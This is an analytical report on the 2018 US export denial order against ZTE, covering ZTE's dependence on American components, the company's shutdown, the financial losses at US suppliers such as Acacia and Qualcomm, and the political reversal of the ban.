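# The 2018 US export ban on ZTE and its cost to American suppliers

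## What did the April 2018 order forbid, and why could ZTE not work without US parts?

On 15 April 2018 the US Department of Commerce cut off ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, from goods, software and technology under US export jurisdiction. The ban was to run for almost seven years but ended after three months, on 13 July. In that time ZTE stopped most of its business, and American suppliers such as Qualcomm, Intel and Acacia Communications lost a customer. People on both sides of later disputes over chip exports, including exports of AI chips, have drawn on the case because it bears on how much power the United States has over a foreign firm that buys American parts, and on what American sellers lose when the government uses that power.

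ZTE, short for Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment, dates from 1985, when a state-owned aerospace factory and two partner companies set it up together. By 2018 it had 75,000 employees, about $17 billion in annual revenue and business in more than 160 countries, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Tech Giant May Be First Victim*. Its network business with phone carriers brought in 59% of its 2017 revenue, and consumer products, mainly phones, brought in another 32%, according to Caixin Global's *China Should Slash Reliance on Foreign Chips* (2018). Large American carriers avoided ZTE's network gear, but the company was the fourth-largest seller of smartphones in the United States.

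The ban arose from an earlier case. Between 2010 and 2016 ZTE supplied Iran with telecoms networks built on American equipment, in breach of the US embargo, and it made 283 illegal shipments to North Korea. It lied to investigators and set up a 13-member team to destroy records. In March 2017 it agreed to $1.19 billion in civil and criminal penalties, a record for a US export control case (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty*, 2017). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that writes and enforces export controls, suspended $300 million of this for a seven-year probation. It also suspended a seven-year denial order, which bars a firm from any dealing in items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods. ZTE had told the government in two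 letters that it had punished, or would punish, 39 employees for their part in the scheme. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that the letters were false. It had dismissed four senior employees but had not disciplined the other 35 (Stecklow, Freifeld and Jiang, *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens fresh front*, 2018). BIS then activated the denial order.

### The terms of the order

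The order (Federal Register, 2018) first restricts ZTE's own conduct. ZTE could not take part, directly or indirectly, in any transaction involving an item that came from the United States and was subject to the EAR. It could not apply for or use an export licence. It could not negotiate for, order, buy, receive, use, sell, store, transport or finance such items, or benefit from a deal in them in any other way. Read literally, the ban on using these items covered parts already in ZTE's warehouses.

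The order separately barred anyone from exporting or re-exporting an item subject to the EAR to ZTE, or from helping ZTE to get one, for instance by lending it the money. It also barred anyone from acquiring such an item from ZTE once the item had left the United States. The ban on servicing, which the order defines as installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing, covered even equipment with no American content if the work required an American item. For example, a technician who tested a wholly Chinese machine at ZTE with US-controlled software would have broken the order.

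"Person" meant anyone, anywhere, because jurisdiction under the EAR depends on the item rather than the seller's nationality. According to the law firm Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), the rules cover items that are leaving the United States, are of US origin, or contain more than a minimal share of controlled US content. In certain cases, they also cover the direct products of sensitive US technology, or of a plant made from such technology. A distributor in Singapore selling American processors was therefore as bound by the order as the manufacturer. Violators risked a civil penalty of $295,141 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was higher, and up to 20 years in prison.

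Many export controls apply only to listed technologies, but the April 2018 order also covered "EAR99" items, the commercial goods that appear on no control list. The law firm Wiley told clients in *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018) that ZTE could no longer receive even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software. Covington pointed out that anyone could still sell ZTE goods that were not subject to the EAR. It also noted that the order named only ZTE Corporation and its affiliate ZTE Kangxun, so other companies in the group could keep buying if they did not act for those two.

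Suppliers had no time to prepare. BIS warned ZTE on 13 March that it might activate the order, but it did not warn the industry. It issued the order on a Sunday, effective immediately, with no grace period to wind down business, as Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* stressed. The order did not exempt goods that ZTE had already ordered and paid for, and suppliers that had already delivered faced legal complications in collecting payment. The form of the penalty partly explains the lack of warning. The denial order had existed since March 2017, and to activate it BIS needed only to give notice and a chance to respond to ZTE, not to the suppliers, who were not parties to the case.

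### Why the 2016 listing had hurt less

BIS had imposed a similar restriction on ZTE two years earlier, but eased it after 16 days. On 8 March 2016 it put ZTE on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom specified items may go only under licence. As written, the listing was almost as broad as the later order, since exporters needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR and BIS would presume against granting one. But a licensing rule is easy to loosen, and in return for commitments from ZTE, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2016) restored the old rules for ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun from 24 March until the end of June, with renewal possible if ZTE cooperated. BIS extended the licence several times (Reuters, 2017), and ZTE kept buying from American firms until it left the list in March 2017.

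A denial order, by contrast, punishes a violation, binds the punished firm as well as its suppliers, and bars that firm from applying for a licence. Under the regulations, BIS could still authorise particular dealings on an "exceptional basis", but Covington doubted that it would grant relief as broad as the 2016 licence.

The 2016 scare may even have left ZTE less prepared for the 2018 order. According to Cignal AI, a research firm that follows the optical equipment market, the scare led Chinese manufacturers to stockpile components into early 2017. By April 2018, ZTE and its larger rival Huawei had stopped stockpiling because the industry thought the matter was closed.

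### What ZTE bought from American firms

Qualcomm made the main processors and modems in most ZTE phones. The consultancy Canalys put the share at 65% (Freifeld, 2018, *ZTE tells suppliers China trade row may be factor in U.S. ban*), while Cooke, in *ZTE denial and the semiconductor supply chain*, put it at about half. Qualcomm's chips were probably the easiest of the important American parts to replace. ZTE already used chips from MediaTek of Taiwan and Spreadtrum of China in some models, and David McQueen of ABI Research (2018) thought the loss of Qualcomm "may not be too problematic". Bloomberg's *The U.S. Has Banned Chinese Telecoms Firm ZTE From Buying American Tech* (2018) pointed to drawbacks in the alternatives. MediaTek's products generally lagged Qualcomm's in performance, and the other candidate, Huawei, was a direct competitor. Taiwan also told its firms to apply for permission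 before they shipped to ZTE, and MediaTek received its permit only in May, according to Reuters' *Chip designer Mediatek gets Taiwan nod to export goods to ZTE*.

Radio chips were a harder problem. A phone's "front end" is a group of small components between the modem and the antenna that amplify and filter the signal. The American companies Skyworks and Qorvo supplied ZTE with radio chips. McQueen thought that losing front-end parts and Google's software might be the ban's most important effect on ZTE's phones.

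American parts were even harder to replace in network equipment. Intel sold ZTE processors, and Perez's *Chips and software explain ZTE's settlement of US sanction charges* names Xilinx and Intel's subsidiary Altera as suppliers of chips for mobile base stations. Xilinx and Altera specialised in field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Cignal AI listed these chips, and the processors that control traffic in switches and routers, as parts with no source outside the United States. This slightly overstates the case for processors, since Intralink's *The end of ZTE* named two possible Chinese suppliers, Phytium and HXT. However, HXT was a joint venture with Qualcomm and might have fallen under the ban itself. ZTE also had a chip subsidiary with a team working on base-station modems, but Intralink expected it to need a long time to reach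 the level that 5G required.

ZTE's dependence was clearest in optical parts. Acacia's main product was the coherent optical module, which sends and receives data over long fibre links by encoding it in the phase and amplitude of light. Lumentum and Oclaro made lasers and other photonic components. A long-distance network also needs wavelength-selective switches, which steer individual colours of light from one fibre to another, and tunable lasers with a very narrow linewidth, which emit light of almost a single frequency. Cignal AI wrote that these switches and lasers came only from US sources. Japan had capable manufacturers of other optical components, including NEL, Fujitsu and Sumitomo, but Cignal AI's contacts there all said they did not plan to supply ZTE while they waited for guidance from their own government.

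The sources disagree most about software. ZTE's phones ran on Google's Android operating system. The South China Morning Post's *China's 5G expansion plans threatened as ZTE is pinched* said that ZTE could keep Android, because its licence is open-source, but might lose apps such as Google Search, which Google licenses directly. TechCentral's *ZTE could lose access to Android* (2018) said that the operating system itself probably fell under the order. The difference mattered little for sales outside China. Richard Windsor, an independent analyst, told Stecklow and colleagues that it was almost impossible to sell an Android phone there without Google's app store. Inside China, other phone makers already managed with the open-source version.

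Cignal AI argued that even a Chinese chip was off limits if its maker had designed it with American software from Cadence or Synopsys. Covington's account of the rules does not support a claim that broad, because a foreign-made product falls under the EAR as a "direct product" only in certain cases where the technology or software behind it is sensitive.

### How large was the American share?

Published estimates of ZTE's reliance on American components run from 15% to 60%, partly because they measure different things.

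| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post, citing the broker Nomura | Up to 15% | US-made components in ZTE's total bill of materials, 2017 |
| Stecklow and colleagues | 25–30% | Components in ZTE's equipment that US companies provide |
| Perez | Up to 30%, about $2.6 billion a year | Hardware and software from US suppliers, as a share of the bill of materials |
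| Caixin Global, citing the China Semiconductor Industry Association | Up to 40% | Chips and other components bought from US partners |
| ABI Research | 60% | Electronics, apart from the display, in one phone, the Axon M |

None of these estimates is firm. ABI Research took a phone apart, but only one model. Reuters did not say who produced the 25–30% range, which it repeated in later stories. It wrote only that US companies "are estimated" to provide that much. Perez put the share at 30%, but a year earlier, in *China's ZTE sees supply chain in limbo*, had put it at up to 15% for 2015. The estimates may differ partly because some count "US-made" parts and others count parts from US companies, and firms like Qualcomm have most of their chips made in Asia.

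A figure for actual payments gives a rough check. ZTE paid more than $2.3 billion to 211 US exporters in 2017, according to an anonymous senior ZTE official cited in Reuters' *China's ZTE paid over $2.3 billion to U.S. exporters last year* (2018). The official had reason to emphasize how much American firms stood to lose. Still, if $2.3 billion were only 15% of ZTE's spending on materials, the total would be about $15 billion, or nearly nine-tenths of its revenue, which is hard to believe because ZTE also had to pay 75,000 people. At 25–30%, the total would be roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. The middle of the range therefore looks the most plausible, though the payments may include software and licence fees as well as parts.

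The percentage matters less than it seems to, because a manufacturer that lacks one essential chip for a base station can't sell it, however many of the other parts are Chinese. ZTE could in principle have redesigned its products around other components, but that would have taken far longer than the two months or so that Caixin Global estimated its stocks would last.

### The shutdown

They did not last that long. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) told investors in Hong Kong that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased". The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the next day that all three of ZTE's divisions had almost stopped selling and that the company had essentially run out of inventory. ZTE had suspended sales on its website and on its main online shop in China, and carriers such as Telstra in Australia had stopped offering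 its phones. The New York Times found that managers at the Shenzhen plant called workers in for training every other day or so, and that the workers spent the rest of their time in the dormitories. ZTE may have held less stock than outsiders supposed, and it may also have been unwilling to use what it had because of the order's wording.

In its reply to BIS on 16 March, a month before the ban, ZTE said a denial order "would effectively destroy the Company". It asked why it would risk that merely to avoid sending letters of reprimand and cutting some bonuses, and it wanted time to finish an internal investigation before BIS decided. BIS responded in the order that ZTE's reasons for lying were "red herrings" and that more time would not make the false statements true.

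## How much did the ban cost the US suppliers?

American suppliers were already estimating their losses when ZTE announced on 9 May that it had stopped its main operations. Among suppliers with published figures for sales to ZTE, only Acacia and Oclaro got more than 5% of their revenue from the company. Xinhua's *US companies suffer amid punitive ban against ZTE* (2018) gives the percentages for these two firms and the table's share-price falls for 16 April, the first day of trading after the order. Lumentum (2018) gave its own percentage of revenue on an earnings call, and Lightwave's *What's next for ZTE, and optical suppliers, after ban?* (2018) reported figures for the optical firm NeoPhotonics and the chip maker MACOM. On Qualcomm's *QCOM Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), managers estimated the effect on profit but gave no sales figure. A dash in the table marks a share-price fall that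 none of these sources give.

| Supplier | Sales to ZTE | First-day fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Acacia | 30% of revenue, 2017 | 36% |
| Oclaro | 18% of revenue, year to 1 July 2017 | 15% |
| NeoPhotonics | 1% of revenue directly, 3% through ZTE's supply chain, 2017 | – |
| Lumentum | Under 0.5% of revenue, year to March 2018 | 9% |
| MACOM | About $1.6 million in one quarter | – |
| Qualcomm | No figure; about $0.03 a share off one quarter's profit | – |

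Share prices were a poor guide to how much suppliers depended on ZTE. Lumentum's shares had fallen by 20% by 26 April, although ZTE bought almost nothing from it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote that Lumentum "does substantial sales to ZTE", but Lumentum's own figure contradicts this. Investors may have been worried about Lumentum's agreement in March to buy Oclaro, which did business with ZTE, although *Optical Suppliers Tumble After China's ZTE Runs Afoul of U.S* (Katz, 2018) cited analysts who expected the deal to survive. They may also have been worried by news, out by 25 April, that Washington was looking at Huawei, a much larger buyer of optical parts.

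### Acacia

Acacia had the most to lose because it had so few customers. Its five largest provided 70% of its revenue in 2017, according to Acacia Communications' *Form 10-K* for 2018. But ZTE had cut its purchases sharply well before the ban. Acacia Communications' *Form 10-Q* (2018) shows that ZTE's share of revenue fell from 41% in the first quarter of 2017 to 20% in the first quarter of 2018. Total revenue fell from $114.7 million to $72.9 million, so sales to ZTE dropped from about $47 million to less than $15 million. ZTE probably bought less because it had surplus stock. According to Lightwave, several optical component makers reported in 2017 that their sales to China had fallen because equipment makers there held too much inventory. This fits Cignal AI's account of stockpiling after the 2016 scare.

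Some press reports attributed too much of the suppliers' lost revenue to the ban. Worcester Business Journal's *Acacia expecting normal Q3 operations with ZTE back* (2018) blamed the ban for the fall in Acacia's first-half revenue from $193.6 million to about $138 million. But three-quarters of that fall came in the first quarter, which ended two weeks before the ban.

The stock market's reaction was far larger than the sales at stake. Acacia's shares closed at about $25.60 on 16 April, down from about $40. With 40.1 million shares, the company lost roughly $575 million of market value in a day. That equaled almost ten years of sales to ZTE at the rate ZTE was then buying, and the ban had less than seven years to run. Even at the 2017 rate of about $116 million a year, it equaled five years of sales, before any costs. Investors may have expected ZTE to buy more once its surplus ran down.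 They also had reason to think that profit would fall faster than revenue, because Acacia was spending $24 million a quarter on research and development regardless of ZTE's purchases.

Acacia's share price recovered, though anyone who sold in April took a loss. The shares were back at $38.06 in August, and in November and December the company bought back some of its own stock at an average of about $42 a share.

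Most of the inventory write-off was temporary too. Acacia booked a charge of $7.1 million, of which $3.9 million was for finished goods meant for ZTE and $3.2 million was for purchases it had committed to make for ZTE's orders and could not cancel. The charge appears in the first-quarter results, although the ban came later, because Acacia treated the ban as further evidence of what its stock had been worth on 31 March. It reversed about $1.3 million of the charge in each of the next two quarters and $3.3 million in the fourth, leaving a net charge of $1.2 million for the year (Acacia Communications, 2019).

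ZTE also owed Acacia $17.6 million at the end of March, nearly a quarter of what Acacia's customers owed it in total. ZTE had paid part of it by early May, and Acacia expected more before the end of June. The only ZTE-related charge identified separately in Acacia's year-end results is the one for inventory.

Acacia's revenue fell during the ban, but by less than ZTE had been buying. Worcester Business Journal's *Acacia Communications bracing for Chinese ban* reported that the company expected second-quarter revenue to be $7 million to $13 million lower than in the first quarter. It was $65.0 million, a drop of $7.9 million. The ban may not explain the whole drop, since Acacia later wrote that one of its larger customers, which it did not name, had cut its orders substantially that quarter.

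After the ban ended, Acacia Communications' *Form 8-K* (2018) forecast third-quarter revenue of $86 million to $94 million, including about $14 million from a "slow restart" of shipments to ZTE. Even excluding ZTE, the forecast was higher than second-quarter revenue. Actual third-quarter revenue was $94.8 million, just above the top of the range, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Acacia Communications shares up 17% with largest customer back in U.S*. Fourth-quarter revenue was $107.1 million, up 24% from a year earlier.

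Acacia's filings also make it possible to separate the decline in its sales to ZTE before the ban from what happened afterward. The sales figures below are ZTE's reported share of Acacia's revenue multiplied by Acacia's total revenue.

| Period | Total revenue | Sales to ZTE | Sales to other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2017 | $114.7 million | $47 million | $68 million |
| January–March 2018 | $72.9 million | $15 million | $58 million |
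| April–December 2017 | $270.5 million | $69 million | $202 million |
| April–December 2018 | $267.0 million | $53 million | $214 million |

Acacia's revenue fell by 12% in 2018, but almost all of the decline came in the first quarter. Over the next nine months, which included the ban, sales to ZTE fell by about $15 million from a year earlier, while sales to other customers rose by about $12 million. These two figures could be off by a few million dollars because they are based on percentages that Acacia rounds. Operating profit for the nine months was $7.5 million, up from $7.2 million a year earlier, but $5.8 million of the 2018 profit came from the reversed write-offs.

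### Oclaro and the other optical suppliers

Oclaro sold ZTE $105.3 million of parts in its 2017 fiscal year, or about $26 million a quarter. During the ban, its quarterly revenue fell 5%, from $127.3 million to $120.9 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *Oclaro’s quarterly revenue falls 5%, but 100G CFP2-ACO sales again breaks record* (2018). Revenue then rose 9% to $131.7 million in the quarter ending in September. Semiconductor Today's *Oclaro quarterly revenue rebounds by 9% to $131.7m* (2018) attributes the rise mainly to renewed shipments to ZTE.

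Oclaro's sales had been shrinking for some time before the ban. Its revenue was $155.6 million in the quarter to September 2017 and about $139 million in the next. These pre-ban falls, of 10% and then 9%, were larger than the fall during the ban. The rebound is better evidence of ZTE's importance than the dip during the ban, because it broke the downward trend.

Oclaro's revenue from China fell by only $3.6 million during the ban, even though ZTE had been buying more than 10% of its output, which would be at least $12 million a quarter. Revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell by $12.7 million. ZTE's purchases from Oclaro may already have shrunk, as they had at Acacia, or other Chinese customers may have bought more, possibly including Huawei, which accounted for 15% of Oclaro's sales in fiscal 2017.

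All four firms took small charges for unsold stock. Acacia wrote down $7.1 million, Lumentum $3.5 million, Oclaro $3.1 million and NeoPhotonics about $1.5 million, for a total of about $15 million. Lumentum's charge was more than twice what ZTE would normally have bought from it in a quarter. Its finance chief, Aaron Tachibana, said the company could not rework the goods for other customers.

Lumentum could easily absorb the loss, except on any products built to ZTE's design, because it could sell the rest to customers who were already waiting. Its chief executive, Alan Lowe, told analysts that he had seen "no change in overall demand pictures from China". Production capacity was already limiting the company's shipments of wavelength-switching equipment and of pump lasers, which power the amplifiers in long-distance networks.

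NeoPhotonics had expected ZTE and its supply chain to grow to as much as 5% of its revenue in 2018, but said in April that this would not happen. By autumn it was shipping to them again, and it gave this as one reason it expected higher fourth-quarter revenue, according to Semiconductor Today (2018).

### Qualcomm and the larger chip companies

Qualcomm probably lost more money than any of the optical firms, though the loss mattered much less to a company of its size. On 25 April its finance chief, George Davis, forecast revenue of $4.8 billion to $5.6 billion for the June quarter and adjusted earnings of $0.65 to $0.75 a share. The forecast included a reduction of about $0.03 a share, or roughly 4% of earnings, for "expected ZTE order effects across the company". On the same call, Davis said a $310 million restructuring charge equaled $0.18 a share. At that ratio, $0.03 a share is about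 $50 million, more than three times Acacia's sales to ZTE in the quarter before the ban.

Qualcomm made that forecast ten days after the order, when it could not know how long the ban would last. Davis spent much more of the call on the licensing business, where he expected revenue to fall by about $300 million because of a seasonal low, weak demand for phones and new licence terms. ZTE's absence may have cost Qualcomm less than the lost orders suggest. Shoppers who could not find a ZTE phone would often have bought another Android phone, and many of those also contained Qualcomm chips.

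The ban's cost to other large suppliers is harder to estimate. Lightwave, citing the research firm LightCounting, lists Intel and Broadcom among the companies whose chips ZTE used, but gives no sales figures. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its sales to a single customer only when they reach 10% of its revenue. ZTE could not have come near that share at Intel, because it paid all its US suppliers a total of $2.3 billion in 2017.

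### Where the demand went

Phone carriers that had planned to buy from ZTE could wait, buy from a competitor or spend less. Adams (2018), in *Global Optical Equipment Market Down but EMEA Up*, put worldwide optical equipment revenue at $3.5 billion in the second quarter of 2018, 7% lower than a year earlier. Revenue fell 17% in China and 3% in the rest of the world, so China accounted for roughly two-thirds of the decline. Adams, an analyst at the research firm IHS Markit, named lower Chinese spending and the ZTE shutdown together, so her figures cannot separate the effect of the ban from a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

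Huawei's share of the market rose to a record 36% in the same quarter. Huawei may well have won orders from ZTE's customers, but the figure does not prove it, because every remaining firm's share goes up when a competitor stops selling. If a company with 10% of a market drops out and nobody else sells more, a rival with 32% ends up with almost 36%.

Demand for parts held up better than demand for finished equipment. LightCounting found that sales of optical transceivers, the modules that convert electrical signals to light and back, rose from the first quarter to the second despite the shutdown, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *LightCounting* (2018). This was probably mainly because large internet companies spent 80% more on optical infrastructure in the first half of 2018 than a year earlier. Telecoms carriers raised their spending by only 2.6%. American component makers therefore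 lost ZTE's business while another group of customers was quickly increasing its spending.

The best evidence that carriers waited comes from the third quarter, when the ban ended. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* reports that the research firm Dell'Oro ranked ZTE third in the world that quarter by revenue from wavelength-division multiplexing systems, which send many colours of light down one fibre. ZTE was behind Huawei and Ciena and ahead of Nokia. It is unlikely to have ranked third if its customers had left for good.

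Where carriers switched to Huawei, the effect on American firms depended on what they made. MarketWatch's *Ban on U.S. companies selling to China’s ZTE* noted on the first day of the ban that other optical suppliers might be better placed than Acacia because they also sold to Huawei. Acacia's annual report lists Huawei's coherent technology as a competitor. So when a carrier replaced a ZTE system with a Huawei one, Oclaro might still sell a laser for it, while Acacia would probably lose the sale.

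### How much was lost for good?

Acacia's accounts allow a rough estimate of its lost sales. It sold ZTE about $53 million of goods between April and December, nearly all of it after the ban ended on 13 July, because the ban had begun in mid-April. That is around $27 million a quarter in the second half of the year, compared with $15 million just before the ban. If ZTE would otherwise have kept buying $15 million a quarter, it would have spent about $44 million over the nine months, less than it actually did, so the ban only delayed Acacia's sales. If ZTE's demand was already recovering and it would have bought $27 million in the second quarter too, Acacia lost about $27 million in sales. The loss was probably between zero and $27 million, or at most 8% of the year's revenue.

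Three months of ZTE's purchases from all US suppliers, at the 2017 rate, come to about $560 million. This is an estimate of the sales that the ban interrupted, and the permanent loss was presumably much smaller. Acacia's shareholders alone lost about as much on paper on 16 April, which is a good reason not to use share prices to measure the damage.

Published accounts do not give enough information to calculate the permanent loss for American suppliers as a group. Acacia, Oclaro, NeoPhotonics, Lumentum and MACOM together received about a tenth of what ZTE paid to American exporters. Much of the rest presumably went to makers of processors, radio chips and software, such as Qualcomm, Intel, Skyworks and Qorvo. Their financial results combine sales to ZTE with sales to hundreds of other customers, and a phone chip that ZTE did not buy in May may have gone into a competitor's phone in June.

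The 2018 accounts would also exclude any sales that suppliers lost later because ZTE or another Chinese buyer chose a part from elsewhere for its next product. Lowe said that Lumentum's phone sensors take about two years to go from the first work with a customer to production. With a similar delay, a decision made during the ban might not have affected an American supplier's sales until 2020.

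## Who pressed for relief, and did the suppliers' losses bring it about?

On 13 May, four days after ZTE told investors that it had stopped its main operations, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working on a way to get ZTE "back into business, fast". The post, as reproduced in Shen's *Saving ZTE Isn’t Just About Chinese Jobs* (2018), gave only one reason, "Too many jobs in China lost", and did not mention American companies.

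Trump brought up the American suppliers a day later, after politicians had asked why he was worried about Chinese jobs. In a second post, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, he wrote that ZTE "buys a big percentage of individual parts from U.S. companies". He added that the matter also reflected the trade deal he was negotiating with China and his personal relationship with Xi.

Trump repeated all of this on 22 May (the Trump administration's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Moon Jae-in of South Korea*, 2018). He told reporters that Xi had asked him to look into the case and that he was doing so "as a favor". He said that because ZTE bought so many parts from American firms, closing it meant "you're really hurting American companies, also". He denied that there was a deal but said he had in mind a fine of perhaps $1.3 billion, a new board and management, strict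 security rules, and a requirement that ZTE buy a large share of its parts from American companies (WTO Center's *Trump*). Three days later he posted that he would let ZTE reopen and that it "must purchase U.S. parts", according to POGO's *Paper Cuts*.

### The June settlement and the July order

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced an agreement on 7 June, and BIS approved it the next day. The table compares its main terms with those of the 2017 settlement that ZTE had broken.

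| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $892 million, of which $361 million to BIS | A further $1 billion, to Commerce |
| Suspended penalty | $300 million | $400 million, held in escrow |
| Probation | 7 years | 10 years |
| Suspended denial order | 7 years | 10 years |

Press reports usually put the new penalty at $1.4 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) gives a civil penalty of $1.761 billion, which includes the $361 million that ZTE had paid BIS in 2017. The false letters raised the most ZTE could have to pay by $1.1 billion, less than either figure, because ZTE already stood to lose the $300 million that BIS had suspended in 2017.

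ZTE also had to replace its entire board and senior leadership (Akin Gump). For ten years it must keep a team of compliance coordinators whom BIS selects and oversees (Crowell & Moring, 2018), and it must submit nine audit reports on its export compliance (JD Supra). If it commits no further violations, it gets the $400 million back at the end (The Express Tribune). The termination order lists the main terms but does not require ZTE to buy American parts.

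BIS ended the denial order on 13 July, after ZTE had paid the $1 billion and put the $400 million in escrow. Suppliers had to wait five weeks after the settlement, about two-fifths of the ban's length, before they could ship again. BIS had a good reason to wait for the money, but if its main aim had been to help American suppliers, it could have let them ship as soon as ZTE signed.

### The Senate's attempt to restore the ban

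Senators tried to undo the settlement before it took effect. A bipartisan group that included the Republicans Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio added an amendment to the annual defence bill to keep the ban in place, and the Senate passed the bill 85 to 10 on 18 June (The National Interest's *Can China Buy Its Way Into Better Trade Relations With America?*). That count overstates support for the ban, because senators were voting on the whole defence budget. The House had passed its own version in May, before the settlement, so the two chambers had to agree on a common text.

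Lawmakers dropped the ZTE provision on 23 July, ten days after the ban had ended. Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China’s ZTE* (2018) reports that the White House had lobbied heavily against it. The Congressional Budget Office had also counted the provision as a cost because the government would forgo about $1.3 billion from ZTE. One congressional source believed the budget score was real but that Democrats had been "happy to use CBO as cover", since Congress could have found the money elsewhere. The final law instead barred the federal government from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment, which cost American component makers nothing directly.

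### What investors expected

Suppliers' shares rose in response to Trump's first post. On the morning of 14 May, Acacia was up 11.4% at $35.08, Oclaro 6% and Lumentum 3.8%, according to Schaeffer's *3 Tech Stocks Surging on Trump's ZTE Tweet* (2018). Acacia's rise of about $3.60 recovered a quarter of what the shares had lost on the first day of the ban. The shares had already regained around $6 before the post, so some investors may have been expecting relief or may have decided that the April fall was excessive.

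Part of the jump may have come from short sellers rather than expected sales. Investors had sold short almost a quarter of Acacia's freely traded shares, and they have to buy shares back to close their bets, which pushes the price up further. Lumentum's shares may have risen partly because of a mistake. Schaeffer's passed on a report that ZTE provided 5–10% of Lumentum's revenue, more than ten times the company's own figure.

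After the Senate vote, Acacia's shares fell nearly 5% in early trading, or about $1.70 from a close of $35.26, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Acacia Communications stock down after Senate upholds ZTE ban*. If investors thought a restored ban would cost them about $14 a share, as the original had, they had raised its probability by only about 12 percentage points. They were right not to panic, though some of the risk may already have been in the price, since the amendment had been public for a week.

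### Who lobbied

ZTE itself hired Hogan Lovells, which began work on 18 April, three days after the order, and registered the order as the subject of its lobbying (Hogan Lovells, *Lobbying Registration*, 2018). The firm's team included Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator. Its quarterly report, signed on 20 July, lists contacts with both houses of Congress, Commerce, the Treasury and the Executive Office of the President about the order and the defence bill (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2018). ZTE spent almost $1.4 million on lobbying from April to June, more than five times its previous quarterly record (Bloomberg, *Facebook Sets Lobbying Record Amid Cambridge Analytica Fallout*).

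Hogan Lovells also hired Mercury Public Affairs to arrange meetings with officials about the sanctions, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2018) shows. Bryan Lanza, who had worked on Trump's campaign, did some of Mercury's work for ZTE, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s ZTE taps Joe Lieberman for Washington damage control*.

The American Conservative's *How D.C. Lobbyists Got China's ZTE Off the Hook* argues that this campaign helps to explain the reversal. The evidence is mostly the order of events, which fits the argument poorly. Mercury registered on 24 May, 11 days after Trump's first post. Hogan Lovells started early enough to have influenced the reversal, but its filings do not give the dates of its contacts or the names of the officials, so it is unclear from them whether anyone reached the White House before 13 May. The lobbyists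 may have done more to defeat the Senate's amendment, although the president opposed it too.

Lobbying by the American suppliers is much harder to document. Qualcomm's filing for January to March, also a U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2018), does not mention ZTE, but it covers the months before the ban. A filing that appears to be Intel's, a U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2019) on work done in 2018, lists talks with officials about export controls "impacting commercial 5G technology and devices". Those talks could have been about ZTE, which makes 5G equipment, or about the export control law then before Congress. The large business groups also disclosed lobbying on trade with China, but they campaigned mainly against tariffs.

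At least one supplier probably complained to Commerce, and companies can do so without leaving a public trace. Lobbying was more visible in 2019, when the government restricted sales to Huawei. Reporters found that Qualcomm and others were lobbying for exceptions, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, acknowledged that it had arranged consultations with officials (Oman Observer's *US chipmakers quietly lobby to ease Huawei ban*). In 2018, ZTE itself made the suppliers' case in public. Its statement on the order warned of damage to "a large number of U.S. companies" (ZTE), weeks before Trump used the same argument.

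### Qualcomm's second interest

Qualcomm had more at stake in Beijing than its sales to ZTE. It wanted to buy NXP, a Dutch chip maker with a large automotive business, and needed approval from nine competition authorities. By June, all but China's had agreed (RCR Wireless). The official objection concerned competition, but RCR Wireless' *China’s review of Qualcomm/NXP deal still murky* suggested that the purchase might become a bargaining chip in the wider dispute, as ZTE was.

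China never approved Qualcomm's purchase of NXP. The agreement expired on 25 July, 12 days after BIS had lifted the ban, and Qualcomm owed NXP $2 billion in compensation (Printed Electronics Now, 2018). That was about 40 times the profit that Qualcomm had expected to lose in a quarter from ZTE's missing orders. Qualcomm therefore had a strong reason, apart from its sales to ZTE, to want the dispute settled. This does not show that Qualcomm lobbied for relief, and if American negotiators expected China to approve the purchase in return for relief, they did not get that approval.

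### Why did Trump reverse the ban?

The evidence is strongest for Xi's request. Chinese officials had objected to the ban at trade talks in Beijing in early May, and said the American delegation had agreed to tell Trump (Euronews, 2018). John Bolton, who was Trump's national security adviser at the time, later described in his memoir a call between the two presidents on 8 May. By his account, Trump said he had already told Ross to work something out. Xi replied that he would then owe Trump a favour, and Trump answered that he was doing it because of Xi (Zheng, in *John Bolton book reveals ‘Xi Jinping’s personal appeals to Donald Trump’*).

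Bolton had become a harsh critic of Trump by the time he published this, but other statements support his account. Trump said on 17 May that Xi had asked him to look at the ban because it was "very harmful to them in terms of their jobs" (The Washington Times, 2018). Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser and a critic of China, said on television in June that the president had acted "as a personal favor to the president of China" (Price).

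The trade talks are harder to separate from the favour, because Navarro also said it was meant to show goodwill for "bigger efforts" (FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal*). The proposal to relieve ZTE came alongside a Chinese offer to remove tariffs on American farm goods, though a source told reporters that the White House had insisted the case was "not a bargaining chip" (Meyer, 2018). Trump's post of 14 May undercuts that denial. He also wanted China's help with North Korea, whose leader he was due to meet on 12 June, and said on 22 May that he had this in mind whenever he discussed trade with China.

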